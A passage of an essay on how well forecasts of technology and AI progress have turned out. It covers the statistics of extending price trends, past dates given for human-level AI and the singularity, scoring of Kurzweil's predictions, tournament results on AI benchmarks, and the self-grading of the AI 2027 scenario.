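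Some of this should apply to technology. Precise questions and stated probabilities make any forecast easier to score, and someone with a good record on one-year questions is a reasonable choice for longer ones. The success rates apply much less well. Power changes hands regularly in a democracy, which gives forecasters a base rate to start from, but borders seldom move, so someone who always predicts no change will nearly always be right. The same strategy works for sharp accelerations of technology. A forecaster who had said every year since 1900 that world growth would not jump tenfold in the next few years would have a perfect record, but that record would tell us almost nothing about their ability to foresee such a jump.

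### How far ahead a trend can be extended

Forecasts of a price or a quantity are easier to study, because statisticians can work out how large the errors should be. In a model called a random walk with drift, the price of a technology falls by the same percentage each year on average, but random shocks make it fall faster in some years and slower in others. Each shock shifts the price permanently.

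A forecaster who extends the trend makes two kinds of error. The first comes from future shocks. They partly cancel out, so if a typical shock has size σ, the combined effect of h years of shocks is about σ√h. The second comes from the trend itself. A forecaster with m years of data will misjudge the average yearly fall by about σ/√m, and this mistake is repeated in every year of the forecast, so it grows to hσ/√m. The two errors are independent, which means that their squares add up:

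typical error = σ√(h + h²/m)

With 20 years of data, the typical error 20 years ahead is σ√(20 + 20), or 6.3σ. At 40 years ahead, it is σ√(40 + 80), or 11σ. The two kinds of error are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. For longer forecasts, most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the true trend.

Dividing this error by the average yearly fall in price gives the error in the date. For example, if the price falls by 10% a year and the forecast is off by 63%, the price will reach a given level about 6.3 years early or late. The table shows the results for three technologies with yearly shocks of 10%, using 20 years of data. The percentages are on a logarithmic scale, so they can be added from year to year.

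| Average yearly fall in price | Typical error on a date 20 years ahead | Typical error on a date 40 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 years | 4 years |
| 10% | 6 years | 11 years |
| 3% | 21 years | 37 years |

Fast trends give much more precise dates than slow ones, because a bad year causes a shorter delay when a price is falling quickly. Computing belongs near the top of the table, since a price that halves every 2.5 years falls by 28% a year on this scale. The table shows typical errors, and about a third of outcomes would fall outside them. A 95% range is roughly twice as wide, or about 22 years either way at the 40-year horizon for a price that falls by 10% a year.

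The formula assumes that the underlying trend never changes, but in practice trends do change, as those in computing power and world population both did. More years of data always reduce the error in the formula, but older data will mislead the forecaster if the trend has since changed. The errors in the table are therefore closer to a minimum than to a realistic estimate.

### From a trend to an event

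To date an invention from a price forecast, a forecaster also has to know what price is low enough. If the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, misjudging how much computing transformative AI needs by a factor of 1,000 moves the date by 25 years. Cotra's anchors span a much wider range than that. The error from the price trend is only about two years at a 20-year horizon.

The historian Henry Adams made a similar leap more than a century ago. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how he noticed that coal production kept doubling and took this as evidence of a general law of accelerating progress. He then extended the law to human thought and concluded that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams had no data connecting coal production with thought, so a better forecast of coal production would not have improved his date.

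Inventions are also harder to forecast than prices because they may never happen. This is probably a large part of why the 1964 experts did so badly. To be right, they had to judge correctly whether people would ever build each invention, whether anyone would pay for it, and when. In Kahn and Wiener's case, engineers could build ballistic missile defence, but not cheaply enough to meet the forecast.

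Forecasters also learn much faster from predicting a trend than from predicting an unprecedented event. They can check a forecast of computing prices every year and adjust it. This is how reviewers could tell within six years that Cotra had been right about hardware prices and wrong about algorithms. Until an unprecedented event happens, its forecasters learn each year only that it hasn't happened yet. In 2035, a forecaster who expects a sharp acceleration in 2040 and one who expects it in 2070 could have identical records.

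## How forecasts about AI and the singularity have turned out

By the definitions most forecasters use, human-level AI does not exist yet and no singularity has happened. Every forecast date for either event that has already passed was therefore too early, and no forecast can be shown to be too late until the event happens. So far, forecasts that were too late can be identified only for smaller milestones, such as benchmark scores and mathematics competition results, many of which AI reached sooner than forecasters expected.

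### Dates that have passed

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an American economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can. That year, Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist before 2000. The later forecasts in the table come from AI Impacts' list of published analyses.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Event | Expected date |
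|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1965 | Machines can do any human work | By 1985 |
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | Probably by 2000 |
| Good | 1970 | Human-level AI | 1993, give or take ten years |
| Moravec | 1978 | First machines that think as well as people | About 1988, if software kept pace with hardware |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | Singularity | 2021 |
| Peter Voss, an AI entrepreneur | 2007 | Human-level AI | Before 2017, probably before 2012 |

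Moravec and Yudkowsky relied mainly on hardware trends, and Good's 1970 date also depended partly on cheap, fast components. Voss instead based his forecast on the belief that other researchers were taking needlessly difficult routes and that shortcuts probably existed. Moravec's condition about software was not met, so strictly speaking his forecast was never tested.

Other dates on the list have not yet passed. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote in 2009 that he expected human-level AI in 2028. David Waltz predicted in 1988 that computers would match the brain in 2017 and that human-level AI might take another 20 years. Richard Sutton gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. If AI Futures Project is right about 2027, Legg's date will be one year too late and Waltz's about ten. Only predictions whose dates have passed can be scored today, which makes the forecasters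 as a group look hastier than they may turn out to be.

In 1993 Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence in less than 30 years, a period that ended in 2023. He also said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. It did not come before 2005, and as of late November 2026 about four years of that window remain. AI systems now outperform people at many separate tasks, but Vinge meant a mind that surpasses people in general. He gave no probability. If "surprised" meant a 10% chance of a later date, an arrival in 2035 would be only weak evidence against his forecast.

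### Twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for patterns in 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to one year, taking the middle of a range or the year with a 50% chance. He sometimes had to judge what a prediction meant, for example whether "during this century" was a range or a deadline.

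The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of 50 years between forecasts were common. Forecasters most often chose a date 16 to 25 years ahead, in 21 of 62 predictions labelled expert and 13 of 33 labelled non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had no visible advantage.

They had reasons to expect this. One was that forecasters lack feedback on their predictions of unprecedented events. Another was that forecasters are better at estimating how long a known amount of work will take than when someone will have a new idea. Mathematicians, for instance, seldom predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. A forecast that AI will arrive once computers match the brain assumes that the remaining work requires no new ideas, and Armstrong and Sotala found that many forecasters never defended that assumption.

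But the comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that Armstrong and Sotala's published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and a journalist who cited a researcher could count as an expert. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with the correction.

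Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who had made them.

| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| People working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". People who work on AGI expect it soonest, as they did in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The table can't show which group is most accurate, because human-level AI has not arrived. After the correction, every group except the last still prefers dates about 20 years away.

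Sound reasoning can lead a forecaster to keep predicting that AI is 20 years away. Someone who believes that AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving each year, whatever has happened so far, will always have a median forecast of 20 years from now. Few people in the database seem to have reasoned this way, and most gave a date without probabilities. The median wait in AI Impacts' latest survey is also within the popular range, but it has shrunk with every survey.

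### Within the forecaster's lifetime

A common explanation for early dates is that forecasters hope to live long enough to benefit. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would be able to copy their minds into computers. Each colleague's predicted date was close to the year they would turn 70. In 2007 Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine generalized this into the Maes–Garreau law, named after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. According to this law, people place most hopeful predictions about technology at the latest date within their own lifetimes.

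Armstrong and Sotala tested the claim that fear of death determines the date a forecaster predicts, using 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12 of the dates, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the 60 years around that point, about 17% would have done so. The data therefore give little support to the claim.

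The looser claim that people usually expect AI within their own lifetime could still be true, but we could infer little from it about their motives. A 35-year-old who predicts AI in 20 years expects to live to see it, whether the date comes from wishful thinking or from a careful study of computer prices.

### Scoring Kurzweil

Kurzweil made enough dated predictions for others to calculate a success rate. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes the worlds of 2009 and 2019 in detail. In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed his predictions for 2009 and judged 86% of them correct or essentially correct. Volunteers recruited by Armstrong judged about as many of them right as wrong, which Armstrong considered a good result for ten-year predictions.

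Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did much worse. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, Armstrong split them into 105 statements, which 34 volunteers judged.

| Judgement | Share of assessments |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

Kurzweil's score for 2009 differs from the volunteers' partly because they counted predictions differently. Readers commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out that Kurzweil and Armstrong had divided the text into predictions at different places. If a prediction has three independent parts, each with a 70% chance of being right, someone who scores the parts separately will mark about 70% of them right on average, but someone who requires all three to be right will mark the prediction right only 34% of the time. One reader who required every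 part to be right gave Kurzweil 10 to 20%, whereas Armstrong had given him more than 50%.

Vague wording also affects the scores, as it did for the 1964 forecasts. Kurzweil knows what he meant, so he may give himself credit for a prediction that someone else would misread, but he also has an interest in a high score. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* found his predictions difficult to score.

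Differences in counting are less likely to explain the drop between 2009 and 2019, because Armstrong used volunteers both times. Predictions 20 years ahead seem to have been harder than predictions ten years ahead. But many of the failures had the same cause, because one mistaken belief can make a dozen predictions false. For example, Kurzweil expected virtual reality to become so good and so common that a phone call could convince someone the caller was in the room.

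A poor score on consumer technology is also weak evidence about Kurzweil's best-known forecast, human-level AI in 2029. That date seemed extreme for most of the past 25 years, but by July 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus's stronger AGI question was only about three years after 2029.

### Steps that came sooner than expected

Of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 38 now have known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on those 38. The next table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened on four questions about AI.

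| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, especially the superforecasters. Multiplying the probabilities each group gave to the four actual results produces a figure about 65 times as high for the experts as for the superforecasters. That ratio greatly exaggerates the evidence in the experts' favor, because the questions were not independent. The unexpectedly fast improvement of language models affected all four.

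The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, more than 30 times the real amount. Experts were further off than superforecasters on both questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38.

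AI researchers' record is more balanced. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, they estimated when a leading laboratory would be able to do each of 32 narrow tasks. Levermore (2023) judged that AI had done ten of the tasks by February 2023, and estimated from the researchers' probabilities that they had expected about nine. The researchers had given eight of the tasks at least an even chance of being done by then, and AI had done four of those eight.

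Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.27 if they had expected each task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected each task to come 1.5 times sooner.

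The forecasters expected progress too late in text and code and too early in robotics and games. They gave AI an even chance of writing good Python code and answering open-ended questions well by 2026, and Levermore judged that it did both by early 2023. By then, AI had missed their dates for folding laundry and for beating people at the video games *Angry Birds* and *StarCraft*. This pattern supports earlier dates for automated AI research, which consists largely of code, but not for a general acceleration that depends on machines in factories and laboratories.

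Levermore's judgements stop in 2023, and some of the longer-range forecasts now also look too late. The researchers gave AI an even chance of winning the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, by 2051. The 2025 Olympiad result makes a wait of another quarter-century seem unlikely, though it is not conclusive because the Olympiad is for school students.

Even people who follow AI closely have made similar mistakes recently. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions its author made in mid-January. By early March, the prediction about how long a software task AI could complete already looked too cautious. The author had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, later decided that this had been proved wrong, and then found the case less clear than it had seemed.

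However, the same forecasters can be too optimistic about one measure of AI progress and too pessimistic about another. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which people forecast AI's results for the year. They expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the best score was 81%. They underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

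### Grading AI 2027

AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, contains many dated figures. Its own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), calculates a pace for each one, where 1 means that reality is on schedule and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65.

The separate results varied widely:

- SWE-bench Verified was supposed to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%.
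- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months late.
- The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was on schedule by one of the group's own curves and at 0.66 of the expected pace by another, which the group had published with an error in it.

The average depends on how these results are grouped. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The AI Futures Project averaged by category instead, because it considers computing power a less useful sign of how capable AI is.

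The group converted the pace into dates by stretching the rest of the scenario. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, which begins 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become about 32, so the process would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. When the group also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the period moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

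In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put the pace at 0.7 to 0.9 and used 0.75 as a single figure, which implied automated coding in mid-2027. Part of the rise may come from their dropping the older benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench one that had gone badly. They also thought the scenario's account of coding in early 2026 had been very accurate and its account of mid-2026 less so. For example, China had not merged its AI projects as described, and a survey showed no rise in how much the public cared about AI.

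Like Kurzweil, this group graded its own forecasts and could be tempted to grade generously, but it published its predictions and judgements in a spreadsheet, so others can check them. A harder problem is that the pace measures only how fast AI is moving through the scenario's early stages. If the scenario is wrong about what follows automated coding, a pace of 1 up to that point would not make the ending any more likely.

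The authors became more cautious during 2025 and moved their dates later, but then moved them earlier again. In January 2026, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) relayed a report in *The Guardian* that the authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in November the whole group moved its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027.

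Good forecasts can reverse like this. A forecaster who knows that next year's date will be earlier should use the earlier date now, so good revisions should be hard to predict. By this standard, dates that move both ways are more reassuring than AI Impacts' survey medians, which have moved earlier three times in a row. But the size of the changes shows how much the forecasts depend on the latest few months of evidence. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030 when the group's model gave December 2028, and in August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked more accurate. Three months later he expected an even more capable system in 2027.

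### From benchmarks to a sharp acceleration

People who predicted benchmarks well might also be better at predicting an acceleration. Levermore cites evidence that forecasting skill carries over from one subject to another. In the 2022 tournament, educated members of the public were far less accurate than experts or superforecasters, so skill matters for short-term questions. Most routes to a sharp acceleration this century also begin with AI becoming much more capable. Anyone who repeatedly underestimates its progress will probably also predict the later steps too late.

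The tournament's data do not support this. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risks, including those from AI, and found correlations close to zero. This is only indirect evidence about acceleration, because the comparison concerned catastrophes. The 38 questions, which covered several subjects, are also a small sample for judging accuracy.

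Short-term questions may also reward skill at extending trends rather than at predicting breaks in them. Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly concluded from five famous AI predictions that models do better than expert judgement. But a sharp acceleration would break the trend, and formulas that extend the trend or assume no change cannot predict that.

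Fast progress on benchmarks is also compatible with both a general acceleration of technology and rapid improvement in AI alone. Suppose a person thinks three possibilities equally likely: AI improves slowly, AI improves quickly but the rest of technology doesn't, or AI improves quickly and everything speeds up. If the benchmark results of the past few years had a 10% chance under slow improvement and a 60% chance under each of the others, they would lower the probability of slow improvement from 33% to 8% and raise each of the others to 46%. More results of the same kind would bring the probability of a general acceleration closer to 50% but never above it, because they are equally likely in both fast cases.

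Forecasters need results from outside AI to tell those two cases apart. Some of the tournament's questions that close in 2030 could help. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%. Others are about what share of American output comes from software and information services, and how many people in rich countries are working or looking for work. If AI keeps passing tests while those figures hardly change, the people who expected fast AI progress and slow economic growth will have the better record.
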